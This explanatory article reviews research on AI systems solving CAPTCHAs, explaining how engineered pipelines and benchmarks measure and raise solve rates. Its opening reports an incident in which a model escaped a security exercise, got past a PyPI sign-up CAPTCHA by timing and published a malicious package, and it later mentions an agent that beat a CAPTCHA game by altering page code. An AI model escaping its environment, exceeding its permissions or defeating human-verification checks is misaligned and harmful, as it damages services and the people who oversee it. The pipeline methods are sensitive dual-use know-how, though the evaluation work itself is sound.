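# How scaffolding should count when measuring AI attacks on human-verification tests

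## CAPTCHAs, models and the software around them

A CAPTCHA is an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The name dates from 2003 and stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Websites use CAPTCHAs to protect anything a program could abuse in bulk. Searles and Tsudik (2023), in *Observing CAPTCHAS "in the Wild"*, describe bots that pose as human visitors to copy content, open accounts, post fake reviews or buy up tickets and reservations. One fake account does little harm, but a program can open thousands, and CAPTCHAs are meant to stop it from doing so.

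An incident that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 suggests how much a CAPTCHA can still hinder a model. Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's models, reached the open internet during a misconfigured security exercise and tried to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an account, and the sign-up page had a CAPTCHA. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you*, the model failed a puzzle with five letters and another with crocodiles, and got through only once it moved between the sign-up steps before a security token expired. So at least part of the obstacle was timing rather than image recognition. Anthropic reports that the model then published three versions of the package and that 15 outside systems installed it.

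### From distorted letters to reasoning puzzles

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters because the text-recognition software of the time could not read them. Searles and Tsudik note that by 2014 automated tools read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy. Designers moved on to grids of photographs in which the visitor picks out every traffic light, and to sliders that fit a missing piece into a picture. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an overall shift from puzzles that are hard to read to puzzles that are hard to reason about. A recent puzzle may ask the visitor to add up dice, find a route through a drawing or click in a set order, so a solver has to perceive, reason and then act precisely on the page.

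Services began to assess the visitor as well as the puzzle answer. Products such as reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare Turnstile estimate how trustworthy visitors are before deciding whether to ask them to do anything. @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか？* (2026) lists browser characteristics, cookie history, request frequency and patterns of use among the signals that bot-detection products combine. The term *human-verification check* covers both the visible puzzle and these hidden signals. Many experiments use puzzles hosted on the researchers' own machines, so they test only the visible puzzle.

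A service measures how often machines solve its puzzles to find out whether the defence still works. People who build AI agents want the machine to succeed, because a CAPTCHA in the middle of a booking stops the agent and every later step fails too. The PyPI case is enough reason for people who evaluate AI systems for dangerous abilities to measure this as well, since a model that can register its own accounts can do more damage without help.

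Their measurements disagree, sometimes wildly. Searles and Tsudik set the accuracy of their human participants, 50 to 85% depending on the puzzle, beside published attacks that reached 85 to 100%. Two years later Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Open CaptchaWorld*, gave nine AI models control of a browser and 20 types of modern puzzle. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, and people solved 93.3%. The puzzles had changed, but so had the attackers. The bots in the earlier comparison came from separate papers on attacking particular kinds of CAPTCHA, whereas Luo and colleagues tested general-purpose models that nobody had prepared for the task. The confusion has lasted. In September 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier put the Claude transcript next to reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had beaten all 48 levels of a browser game made of CAPTCHA-like puzzles. "It's hard to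 know what to believe right now," he wrote in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*

### Models and scaffolds

Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things as the attacker. A *model* here is a trained AI system that takes in text and images and returns text. A *model call* is one request and its answer. A model cannot click on anything by itself, so other software has to take the screenshot, send it to the model, read the reply and move the pointer. This software is the *scaffold*, and the model it calls is the *backbone*. Changing either one can change the score, so a fair comparison of two scaffolds uses the same backbone for both.

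The simplest useful scaffold is a *minimal agent loop*. It shows the model the screen, carries out whatever action the model chooses, shows the new screen, and repeats. Nothing in it is specific to CAPTCHAs. An *engineered pipeline* is a scaffold whose designers have split the task into fixed substeps and assigned each one to a model call or to other code. *Native capability* is what a model achieves in a minimal agent loop, without task-specific engineering. Sun and colleagues, who built a pipeline themselves, write that it remains unclear whether today's screen-operating agents can solve CAPTCHAs as a native capability or need bespoke pipelines.

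### One puzzle, five set-ups

In an invented puzzle, a strip at the bottom of the picture shows a bell, a leaf and an anchor, in that order. Above it, nine icons, including the three from the strip, are scattered at odd angles and in odd colours. The visitor must click those three in the same order and press "submit".

The usual score for such a puzzle is *Pass@1*, the share of challenges a solver gets right on its first attempt. If a solver tries 200 icon puzzles once each and the page accepts 120 of its answers, its Pass@1 is 60%. An answer with only two of three icons correct counts as a failure. Since a real attacker can often try again, evaluators also use *Success@k*, the probability of at least one success within k attempts. If each attempt independently had a 60% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in three attempts would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

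Real attempts are not independent in this way. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report that their own small model solved 70.5% of puzzles on the first attempt and 86.0% within five. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 99.8% within five. On some puzzles another attempt nearly always helps, while on others the model keeps failing. On slider puzzles, its success rate rose from 42.2% to 91.0% over five attempts, close to what independence predicts. When it had to mark every grid cell that an object touches, the rate rose from 9.6% to only 27.5%.

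An evaluator can put the icon puzzle to a machine in at least five ways, with more of the work done in advance at each step:

1. one model call on an image;
2. a model in a minimal agent loop;
3. the same loop with general tools;
4. a pipeline with fixed substeps;
5. a system that adds specially trained detectors or human help.

With a single model call, the evaluator sends the picture and asks for three positions. The designer decides only how to crop the picture, how to word the question, and that the model gets one look with no correction. The model has to read the strip, find the icons and give their positions in one answer. This is a harsh test, and a model can fail it for reasons that have little to do with recognition. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (2026) reports on a study at Bern University of Applied Sciences in which models had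 to click the one ring with a gap in it. The models mostly failed, though their explanations were right. One correctly described the target as a cyan ring in the lower central area but could not produce coordinates accurate enough to hit it.

The minimal agent loop lets the model detect such a miss. After clicking the bell, it can check the new screen to see whether the click registered, then go on to the leaf. The model also decides when it has finished. The designer sets the available actions, the screenshot size and the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues gave the model screenshots, five actions (take a screenshot, click, type, drag, hold) and a limit of 15 steps. Their "Click Order" puzzle is close to the invented one. GPT-5.4 solved 81.5% of these puzzles, Gemini 3.5 Flash 62.0% and Claude Sonnet 4, by then more than a year old, 58.0%; people solved 97.5%. In tests by Luo and colleagues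 a year earlier, none of the nine models solved a single Click Order puzzle, but the puzzles and software were different, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

Even in a loop this simple, a low score needs careful interpretation. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored zero on Click Order because, according to the logs, it never submitted an answer. Its score therefore doesn't show whether it can tell a bell from a leaf.

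General tools give the model more choices. It might enlarge the strip, run a few lines of code to compare shapes, or consult a list of the page's buttons. The designer chooses the tools, none of which was made for CAPTCHAs, and the model decides which to use and when. The open-source framework Browser Use, which Luo and colleagues ran, roughly fits this description. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes it as giving the model, at each step, a screenshot and a list of interactive elements taken from the page's code. More tools do not guarantee a higher score. Luo and colleagues saw o3 fail an object-matching puzzle because it relied on image file names and page text instead of looking at the pictures, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the framework cannot handle some puzzles that need fine control of the pointer. On the puzzles in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, which were designed to resist such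 agents, the best model in this framework scored 5.9%, compared with 98.8% for people.

A tool can also be specific enough to solve the whole task by itself. The Bern researchers wrote a script, using circle-detection mathematics from the 1970s, that solved all ten of their picture-rotation puzzles in 0.006 seconds each. Without the script, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven of the ten, and GPT-4o and Grok solved one each. With it, GPT-4o and Grok scored perfectly, while Gemini overrode a correct answer and lost a fifth of its score. It would be odd to attribute GPT-4o's improvement to the model itself. Such a tool is task-specific engineering, and a system that contains it should be classed with the pipelines even if the loop around it is simple.

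In an engineered pipeline, the designers have worked out beforehand how to solve the puzzle. The system of Sun and colleagues first crops the puzzle out of the page. It then makes the model list the items in the scene and count them exactly, so for the icon puzzle the model must record nine icons and their positions before it plans any click. Next, the system examines the area around the proposed click more closely and checks whether the plan still works when it shifts or recolours the picture. The model still has to recognise the bell, but the designers have already decided that it should count first and check small icons twice. Halligan and Oedipus, two solvers from 2025, are also engineered pipelines.

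The effect is large. Across 20 puzzle types and three backbones, the pipeline's Pass@1 was 21.3 to 25.8 percentage points above that of a commercial browser agent calling the same backbone. This difference is nearly a *pipeline gain*, which is the score with the pipeline minus the score of the same backbone in a minimal agent loop. It is not exactly one because the browser agent is more than a minimal loop.

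The last set-up adds help prepared for a specific kind of puzzle. For the icon puzzle, a designer might collect thousands of labelled bells, leaves and anchors, train a small, fast detector on them, and use the general model only for doubtful cases. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, built such a system for image grids. Their trained detector handles 70% of challenges alone, a vision-language model is used when the detector's confidence is low, and a fixed controller selects the next step. Together they reach 85.4% accuracy, more than either component alone. Searles and Tsudik write that some bot operators go further and send their puzzles to "CAPTCHA farms", where poorly paid workers solve them in real time. The operator's program then passes the test, but AI may have contributed nothing.

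One case fits the ladder badly. Zhang and colleagues took the same Qwen3.5-9B that never submitted an answer to Click Order and trained it on 12,000 puzzles from their collection. In an unchanged minimal loop, its average over all 20 types rose from 11.4% to 70.5%, and its Click Order score from zero to 93.2%. The scaffold is as bare as before; the task-specific work has gone into the model. By the definition above this is not native capability, though anyone who looked only at the software around the model would take it for that. (They named the trained model CaptchaAgent, which is also the name of the unrelated pipeline by Sun and colleagues.)

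### What a gap between two scores could mean

A model might fail the icon puzzle in a single call while a pipeline built around it succeeds. ZDNet Korea's *"나는 로봇이 아닙니다" 무너지다…AI가 캡차 83.9%까지 풀어냈다* reports something close to this from a Columbia University team that tested commercial models on seven types of real CAPTCHA. The models averaged 15.7% when answering straight from the image, while a pipeline of specialised modules reached 83.9%. The first figure is an average over several models and the second is for one system, so the difference doesn't exactly measure the gain from the pipeline, but it would still be large after any reasonable correction.

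There are three views on how a score achieved with scaffolding should count as evidence about the model, the CAPTCHA, and the danger to a service that relies on it. One is that only the model's own capability should count, because the engineers who built the pipeline are responsible for the rest of the score. Another is that the strongest attack should count, whatever its parts, because a test that some program can reliably pass no longer separates programs from people. The third is that the choice depends on a *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what skill, money, time and access they have. On this view, the score that matters is the one for the set-up this attacker would use.

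## How an engineered pipeline solves a puzzle

Pipelines exist because a model that fails a whole puzzle can often solve most of its parts. *Oedipus* (Deng, Ou and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Google's Gemini on 50 commercial reasoning puzzles of five types, ten times each. When prompted to work step by step, GPT-4 understood the task in 90.1% of trials but solved it in only 21.0%. On average it split a puzzle into 4.4 subtasks and got 2.4 of them right, and one wrong subtask is enough to fail the puzzle.

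The models succeeded at 80.8% of subtasks that required finding objects by one criterion, but only 25.0% of those with two or more criteria. They could point out all the cylinders in a scene, but when asked for the red cylinder, they sometimes gave the wrong place or picked something that was not a cylinder. An obvious remedy is to search for cylinders first and then search among them for a red one. If errors in the two searches were independent, both would succeed about 65% of the time (0.808²), far more often than the combined search.

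### Splitting a puzzle into easy steps

Deng and colleagues built their solver, Oedipus, on this remedy. It takes the puzzle image and its instruction and produces a solution in words, which another program can turn into clicks. To do this, it uses a small purpose-built language with four operations: search, reason, locate and operate. Two rules limit each line of a plan to what the models had managed in the tests. A search may filter by only one attribute, and a reasoning step may return only true, false, unknown or the direction an object faces.

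One example puzzle asks for the number 0 that faces the same way as a yellow letter W. A plan in this language lists all the objects, then picks out the zeros and the W. It then finds which way the W faces, searches the zeros for one that matches, and returns its position. A line that searched all the objects for "a zero that faces like the W" would break the one-attribute rule.

Every step in the pipeline is a model call except one, which runs ordinary code. A language model first writes a plan. A local program then checks that the plan obeys the rules and that each line refers only to things defined in earlier lines, and it sends any errors back to the model for another try. Another model call translates the plan into plain English, and a model that can process the image carries out the steps. The checker's feedback raised the share of correct plans from 59.8% to 93.7% and the share of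 puzzles solved from 39.5% to 63.5%.

But the checker doesn't have access to the picture, so if the model judges that the W faces left when it faces right, the plan is still valid and the answer is wrong. Deng and colleagues chose not to check the answers to individual steps, because the program would have nothing reliable to compare them with and extra model calls cost money. This matters most for orientation, which the models identified correctly in only 32.4% of subtasks. Splitting a task helps only if the pieces are easy, and the language has no easier operations for judging orientation. On one type of rotation puzzle, Oedipus reached only 37.4% even with GPT-4.

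### Turning a puzzle into a search

Halligan, which Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) present in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, takes a different approach. It has the model compare possible answers instead of producing one outright. It treats every visual puzzle as a search problem, in which the instruction becomes an objective and the body of the puzzle becomes a set of states to search. The states are the slider's positions in a slider puzzle, and all the swaps the rules allow in a tile-swapping puzzle.

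Halligan works in three stages. First, the model describes each region of the puzzle, how the regions relate, and what a solved puzzle would look like. It then redescribes the puzzle in a standard vocabulary of *frames* (regions), *elements* (parts that a visitor can move or press) and *keypoints* (numbered places within a region). In this vocabulary, sliders from two different companies have similar descriptions. Finally, the model writes a short program that goes through the possible states, evaluates them and puts the puzzle into the best one.

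*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* describes each tool that the designers supplied for the program to use. For a slider, ordinary code moves the handle and records the picture at each position. A model compares those pictures with the objective, and code then narrows the search to positions near the best match. Other tools call an object detector to mark or enlarge things in the image. For the icon puzzle, code could lay numbered points over the scene, so the model would only have to identify which number is on the bell instead of estimating a coordinate.

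Teoh and colleagues explain that Halligan writes one program for each type of CAPTCHA and reuses it on every puzzle of that type. It therefore plans once per type but makes new comparisons for each puzzle. It is hard to say who wrote the solver, because the model composed the program from parts that people had designed specifically for this kind of work.

Halligan's failures show which parts are weak. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* sorts 1,023 failures from a benchmark of 2,600 puzzles:

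| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o judged or ranked the possible answers badly | 47.7% |
| The answer was nearly right, for example a slider a few pixels off | 27.4% |
| The object-detection tools gave bad output, which misled later steps | 21.3% |
| The system misunderstood the instruction | 3.6% |

As in the tests by Deng and colleagues, the models nearly always understood the task, and most of the problems came in later steps. Halligan's design also limits it in two ways. It fixes its set of states before it starts to search, so it struggles with puzzles that change on their own. It also lacks specialist knowledge. For example, the chess site Lichess has a CAPTCHA that calls for a chess engine, and *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* concedes that an expert would have to add one.

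### Writing the picture down as symbols

If models reason well but see badly, a designer can try to turn the picture into text early, so that later stages can work from the text. Song, Chang and colleagues (2025) do this for grid puzzles in *Reasoning under Vision*. Their system is the Columbia University pipeline that reached 83.9%. It is called the CAPTCHA-X agent, after the benchmark they built alongside it.

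The agent begins by deciding whether a puzzle has a grid. If it does, a language model with special instructions copies the board into letters, one for each kind of picture. In an invented example, the board might become:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| a | c | a |
| b | b | c |
| c | a | b |

Suppose the task is to line up three identical pictures by swapping two neighbours. Once each picture has been replaced by a letter, a model can work out from the letters alone that swapping the c at the end of the middle row with the b below it completes a row of b's.

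Puzzles without a grid take the other branch, where the order is reversed. The model first reasons about what to look for, and another stage then matches the objects in that reasoning to positions in the picture. Both branches end with the same three stages, which check whether the reasoning is coherent, convert it into click coordinates, and click.

Song and colleagues designed these stages around errors they had seen when models reasoned unaided, such as flawed logic and misread grids. Some of these errors evidently remain. With both backbones they tried, the agent did worst on Gobang, in which the visitor completes a line of five, and next worst on reCAPTCHA, which is also a grid puzzle. The fault may lie in the copying or in the reasoning that follows, and scores by puzzle type cannot separate the two. A check for coherence would probably not catch a misread board, since the reasoning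 can be coherent even when the copied letters are wrong. The design also covers only puzzles that a visitor solves by clicking, so it has no branch for a slider or for a button that the visitor must hold down.

Sun and colleagues' CaptchaAgent (the pipeline, not the trained model of the same name) turns the picture into a written description even when there is no grid. It takes a screenshot, the visible text and a list of up to 120 elements from the page's code. Ordinary code picks the largest image on the page as the puzzle. A separate object detector, Grounding-DINO Tiny, then draws boxes around anything in that image that looks like an object.

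The backbone uses this material to write an inventory, which consists of a diagram made of typed characters that marks each object's approximate position and a legend that gives each object's colour, shape and other attributes. The backbone must state the exact number of objects and list which of them contain, overlap, touch or connect to one another, or state that none do. A free-form description of the icon puzzle could mention the bell and the leaf but omit the anchor. With a fixed count, the diagram and the legend have to match, and all later stages refer to the same list.

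The backbone then proposes a click, mark, drag or hold. To check this action, the system enlarges up to three crops around the intended spot. The model may then shift the click or move to another candidate on the list, but it may not add an object to the inventory.

The last check uses altered copies of the puzzle. Suppose the instruction is to click the red cube to the left of the cone. CaptchaAgent can mirror the picture and change "left" to "right", or swap the colours in both the image and the text. The correct cube is the same object in every copy. CaptchaAgent solves each copy, converts the action back to the original picture, and treats actions that land in roughly the same place as equal. If the actions differ, it tries a few more copies and chooses the most common action. Code then confirms that the target is still on the page, performs the action and checks the page again.

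People decided in advance which alterations are safe for which puzzles. They turned off mirroring wherever the answer is a direction, and rotation for puzzles about rotation. Sun and colleagues leave it to future work to build a system that learns these rules itself.

This pipeline fails in three main ways. If the backbone overlooks a small icon in every copy, voting cannot correct the mistake. A diagram made of typed characters can show that one object is left of another but cannot record an angle or a distance precisely. The page may also refresh between the plan and the click, so that a correctly planned click misses its target. According to Sun and colleagues, success is still close to zero on three kinds of puzzle: counting dice, placing a dot at the end of a line, and clicking icons in order, which closely resembles the icon puzzle. The dice results show that having to commit to a count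 does not make it correct. Crowded scenes would also cause trouble, because the number of possible relations grows with the square of the number of objects. Nine icons form 36 pairs, and twenty form 190.

VIPER uses a separate model for most of the visual recognition. In *VIPER Strike*, Qi, He and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that assigns each object to one of 91 categories, each combining a shape, colour and orientation. If the instruction is to click the object directly below the letter T, a parser extracts the reference object and the word "below". A filter then finds the T among the detected objects, and a geometric rule selects a box just underneath it. The language model receives this short list, with the spatial relation between the two objects already identified, and returns one position.

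VIPER's weak points are its fixed categories and its parser. It discards or mislabels any object that fits none of its 91 categories. When Qi and colleagues reworded the questions for 100 pictures, using synonyms, reversed relations and extra references, VIPER's success rate fell from 93.6% to 85.2%, and Oedipus's fell from 65.8% to 45.3%. They did not test whether people could still follow the new wording. They also describe VIPER as working across six commercial providers without retraining for each one. This is true but generous, because the 1,200 labelled pictures used to build the detector came from those same six providers, 200 from each.

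### Five sources of ability

All five systems are scaffolds around a model, but the abilities that solve the puzzle come from different sources: the backbone model, which recognises objects and reasons about them; a second trained model, such as a detector; ordinary code; the designers' knowledge of particular puzzle families; and extra computation, meaning more calls or more attempts on the same puzzle.

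| System | Backbone | Another trained model | Ordinary code | Designers' knowledge | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedipus | Writes the plan, finds objects, reasons | None in the GPT-4 version | Checks the plan against the rules | Four operations, one-attribute rule, sample plans | Rewrites rejected plans |
| Halligan | States the objective, writes the program, compares states | Object detector | Lists states, moves parts, narrows the search | Frames, elements and keypoints; the set of tools | Compares many states |
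| CAPTCHA-X agent | Copies the board, reasons | None described | Performs the clicks | Grid and non-grid branches, a role for each stage | Separate stages to reason and check |
| CaptchaAgent | Writes the inventory, proposes the action | General object detector | Crops, converts coordinates, counts votes | Permitted alterations for each family | Enlarged crops, altered copies |
| VIPER | Chooses from a short list | Detector trained on CAPTCHA pictures | Filters objects, applies geometry | 91 categories, rules for each kind of question | Little: one pass |

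Swapping the backbone model is the easiest way to see how much it contributes. Deng and colleagues ran Oedipus with the same language and checker on GPT-4 and on miniGPT-4, a much weaker open model. Average success was 63.5% with GPT-4 and 14.3% with miniGPT-4. A good plan helps little if the model cannot carry out its steps, such as finding the cylinders.

A second trained model can take over recognition almost completely. When Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the picture and the question, it solved between 7.1% and 31.4% of puzzles, depending on the provider. When they added the detector's list of objects, before any filtering or geometry, it solved between 61.8% and 77.1%. The improvement came from the detector, a separate network trained on labelled CAPTCHA pictures, and GPT-4o's own ability to recognise objects was unchanged.

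Ordinary code does exact work that models do unreliably, such as converting a position in a cropped image into a position on the page, or testing whether one box lies below another. In the extreme case, code solves the puzzle without a model, as the Bern script did for all ten rotation puzzles. That script also depended on people who knew which mathematics would fit the puzzle.

Such knowledge is easy to miss because it is built into the choice of components and rules, and no component supplies it while the system runs. Somebody noticed that clickable puzzles divide into those with a grid and those without, that models search badly by two criteria at once, and that mirroring a picture is harmless unless the question is about direction. The backbone model then works within these decisions, and failures caused by wrong ones are not attributed to it.

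Extra computation helps in a different way, by letting the pipeline take a vote across several copies of the puzzle. Suppose a model picks the right object 60% of the time, always makes the same mistake otherwise, and errs independently on each copy. A majority vote over three copies is then right about 65% of the time. If the model starts at 40%, the vote lowers its accuracy to about 35%. When the wrong answers are scattered, voting can help even a model that is usually wrong, since the right answer may still be the most common one. Voting doesn't help if every copy leads to the same error.

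CaptchaAgent draws on all five sources in a single puzzle, so a correct click is the result of the combination. When the instruction is to click the red cube left of the cone, the detector proposes boxes. The backbone recognises the cube and the cone and works out which cube the instruction means. A rule written by people permits a mirrored copy, and code produces the copy and translates the answer back. The additional model calls supply the votes.

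Sun and colleagues call their experiments training-free, which is correct in the sense that they did not change any model's weights. But other people had already trained the detector, and writing rules by hand for each family of puzzles is also a kind of preparation. Similarly, the label only partly fits Oedipus, which Deng and colleagues present as needing no training. GPT-4 can write plans in their language without fine-tuning (a short round of further training), but they recommend it for weaker models such as GPT-3.5, using at least 20 sample plans.

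### Why "scaffolding" is not one quantity

The designs cannot be ranked by how much scaffolding they have. VIPER makes a single pass with its language model but relies on a detector trained for the task. The CAPTCHA-X agent has no such detector in its published design and divides the work among a series of stages. Either could count as more heavily scaffolded. Program length is not an adequate measure. Oedipus has 1,554 lines of Python and CaptchaAgent about 2,300, but neither figure includes the work that went into the models they call.

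It is more informative to look at which component performs a single substep, such as judging which way an object faces. In Oedipus, the backbone has to judge this from the picture and often fails. In VIPER, the detector has learned labels that include "front" and "side", so the language model can read the answer from a list. Both systems would complete the same step of the plan, but success would be evidence about GPT-4's ability to interpret images in Oedipus and about a purpose-trained detector in VIPER.

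The pipeline gain has the same weakness, since it is a single number for everything the designers added. Two pipelines could each add 20 points to the same backbone, one with a trained detector and the other by asking the model five times and taking a vote. Even the designers cannot always tell where the gain comes from. Sun and colleagues note that they have not compared their altered copies with the same number of plain repeated attempts, so part of the gain may come from extra computation rather than the alterations. Qi and colleagues, who tested VIPER only with advanced language models, write that they cannot fully separate the contribution of their design from the strength of those models.

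## The view that the model's own capability should count

If nobody can say exactly which part of a pipeline produced its score, one response is to leave the pipeline out of the measurement. On this view, an evaluator who wants to know how good AI models are at CAPTCHAs should run each model in a minimal agent loop, report that score as the model's, and list pipeline results separately as the joint work of a model and its engineers. People who hold this view can accept that pipelines work and that some are dangerous. They object only to calling the result a capability of the model.

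### The case for a bare loop

The Bern script let GPT-4o solve every rotation puzzle without making the model any better at looking at pictures. A headline saying that GPT-4o solves rotation CAPTCHAs would be accurate about the model and script together, but would mislead readers by crediting the model alone. Anyone who relied on that headline to predict how GPT-4o would do on another puzzle, or inside another program, would probably overestimate its performance.

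Pipelines are also awkward for comparing models, because designers build them around particular models' faults. Deng and colleagues wrote their one-attribute rule after seeing GPT-4 and Gemini fail at searches with two criteria. A later model that can find the red cylinder in one step gains nothing from that rule but still has to follow it, so Oedipus might understate how much better the later model is. A loop that contains nothing about CAPTCHAs has no such bias, at least not a deliberate one.

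This view appeals to people who evaluate dangerous capabilities mainly because a model's native ability is available to anyone who can use the model, on any task, with no engineering team. Most agents that encounter a CAPTCHA do so while doing something else, such as making a booking or downloading a file. Claude Mythos 5, for example, encountered the PyPI sign-up page during an exercise that had nothing to do with CAPTCHAs. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) points out that specialised CAPTCHA pipelines cannot handle general tasks on a graphical user interface (GUI).

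A fixed loop also lets researchers track progress from one model release to the next. In May 2025 the best agent on Open CaptchaWorld, the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, solved 40.0% of puzzles. By February 2026, according to *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of one common type, picking out a requested animal, and 80 to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two cells to complete a row. These later figures cover only two puzzle types, so they do not show an overall rise from 40% to 90%. But the models had no CAPTCHA pipeline around them and ran on their default reasoning settings. If pipelines had produced both sets of scores, it would be hard to tell whether better models or better engineering explained the difference.

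Researchers who separate a model's own capability from its scaffolding define that capability differently. Chen and colleagues write that hardly anyone has studied whether such agents can "natively internalize" the solving of CAPTCHAs, which sounds like the question Sun and colleagues leave open about native ability and bespoke pipelines. Chen and colleagues use "native" to mean that the model itself chooses every action, with no outside solver. They apply the word to their own agent even though they trained it on about 150,000 worked CAPTCHA solutions, which raised its score on their own puzzles from roughly 30% to over 80%. Their agent doesn't qualify under the stricter definition, which rules out any task-specific engineering.

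Whether the trained agent's skill counts as native depends on the purpose of the distinction. If the purpose is to credit the model rather than its engineers, the agent belongs with the pipelines, because training it on 150,000 purpose-made examples is engineering. The skill does count as native if the purpose is to measure what the agent can use during any task, since the agent keeps most of its general ability and needs no extra software. An evaluator who reports a "native" score therefore has to state whether anyone trained the model on CAPTCHAs, because the loop alone doesn't show this.

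### What benchmarks of this kind have found

Open CaptchaWorld is now mainly of historical interest, but later benchmarks follow its design. MBZUAI, the university where Luo and colleagues work, says in *CAPTCHAs aren't just annoying, they're a reality check for AI agents* (2025) that most demonstrations of web-browsing agents leave CAPTCHAs out. To test agents on them, Luo and colleagues collected images for 20 puzzle types, varied them, added distractors and made sure that each puzzle had exactly one solution. This produced 225 puzzles on working web pages. Annotators also broke each puzzle into the fewest steps of seeing, reasoning and acting needed to solve it. Luo and colleagues call the number of steps the puzzle's reasoning depth.

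The agents got no practice examples. They looked at screenshots and clicked, dragged or typed until they submitted an answer, and each run included one puzzle of every type. In a run of 20 puzzles, each puzzle counts for five percentage points. The gap between 93.3% for people and 40.0% for o3 is therefore about eleven puzzles, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the order of two models a few points apart could easily change if the test were repeated. Luo and colleagues attribute many failures to agents that misunderstood the interface, or that split a simple task into too many steps and overthought it.

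A newer benchmark, *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), gives a much more detailed picture. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Columbia group behind the CAPTCHA-X agent, used it to test eight models on ten families of puzzle in June 2026. The families include typing a short code, dragging a slider into line, swapping misplaced tiles and clicking icons in a given order. The puzzles run in a simulator, where a model sees the page, acts and sees the result, repeating this until it submits an answer, uses up its steps or attempts, or reaches a limit of 20 minutes.

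On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%, while three of the eight models averaged about 20% or less. Opus 4.6 solved more than 96% of puzzles in eight of the ten families, but only 63.0% of those that require completing a line of five on a board and 55.5% of those that require clicking icons in order. The ordered-icon family, essentially the bell, leaf and anchor puzzle, was the hardest overall, with a mean of 21.0% across the models.

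Song, Su and colleagues use the logs to help explain the scores. They report that weak models misread the text or the category they have to find, while middling models often recognise the right target but click in the wrong place. The strongest models mostly fail when they must keep track of an order or of a board that changes as they act. These weaknesses are often hard to see in a pipeline, because its designers add components where the model is weak.

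Song, Su and colleagues also surrounded the puzzles with ordinary web content and decoy buttons, which lowered Opus 4.6's average to 79.2% but hardly changed GPT-5.4's. Scores fell further on harder versions of the puzzles, which exist for five families. In those families, Opus 4.6 averages 97.8% on the normal versions and 62.0% on the hard ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro drops from 73.7% to 24.0%. The hard sliders just have smaller handles and less room for error, so a model can understand such a puzzle and still fail it.

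The choice of puzzles can therefore almost entirely determine a native score. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, where the best model scored 5.9%, is an extreme case. It kept a family of puzzles only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90%. That is a sensible way to design a defence, but it guarantees that scores for similar models will start low. The 5.9% score shows that there are puzzles these models could not solve in that loop, but it is weak evidence of how they would do on the CAPTCHAs that websites already use.

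### When the right answer is not enough

Eight of the HLL families also come in a version with process checks. Normally only the submitted answer counts, but with these checks the record of the model's actions must also fit the way a person would have to solve the puzzle.

The checks depend on the puzzle. For sliders and jigsaw pieces, the record must contain a real drag with a beginning and an end, enough movement in between, and no sudden jumps. When the task is clicking in order, the record must show enough clicks in different places, and their positions relative to the target centres must not be implausibly uniform. When the visitor picks images or a missing patch, the page checks for evidence of selections and rejects a model that keeps repeating the same wrong choice. On boards and tile puzzles, each move may change only as many positions as the rules allow. Song, Su and colleagues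 do not claim to reproduce a real service's full bot detection.

Scores fell steeply for every model that had done reasonably well:

| Model | Ten families, clean page | Eight families, answer only | Same eight, with process checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 58.2% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
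| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

The ranking also changed, with Opus 4.6 falling from a comfortable lead to third place. Its slider score fell from 98.25% to 10.0% and its tile score from 96.5% to zero, although it lost less than three points on the five-in-a-row boards. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about half of its slider score and improved slightly on the boards. So even within one loop, which model is best at CAPTCHAs depends on whether the evaluator looks only at the answer.

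These drops measure the effect of the checks only imprecisely. The checks can change the result only of a correct attempt, so they can never raise the score on a given set of attempts. Yet GPT-5.4's score on tile puzzles rose from 36.5% without checks to 50.25% with them. The two figures must come from different attempts, and Song, Su and colleagues fixed the number of steps and puzzles separately for each batch of experiments. These differences could not account for a fall of 64 points, but they could well account for the 2.5 points between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

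The scaffold may also cause some of the loss. When a model orders a drag from one point to another, other software moves the pointer. If the pointer jumps, the attempt fails the check even if the model chose the right destination. All eight models went through the same evaluation software, so this alone doesn't explain why Gemini did so much better than Opus on sliders. But a native score with process checks partly measures the code that moves the pointer, so it is odd to credit the whole score to the model.

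### A finished game and an unfinished puzzle

The most quoted native results of 2026 come from outside benchmarks. One concerns "I'm Not a Robot", Neal Agarwal's browser game of 48 increasingly silly CAPTCHAs. BGR's *Can You Beat The World's Most Annoying Captcha?* describes a level in which the player has to select pictures of things that have a soul. In September, reports circulated that GPT-6 Astra had finished the whole game by looking at the screen and acting on it as a player would. An earlier agent had finished it in March, but by altering the page's code.

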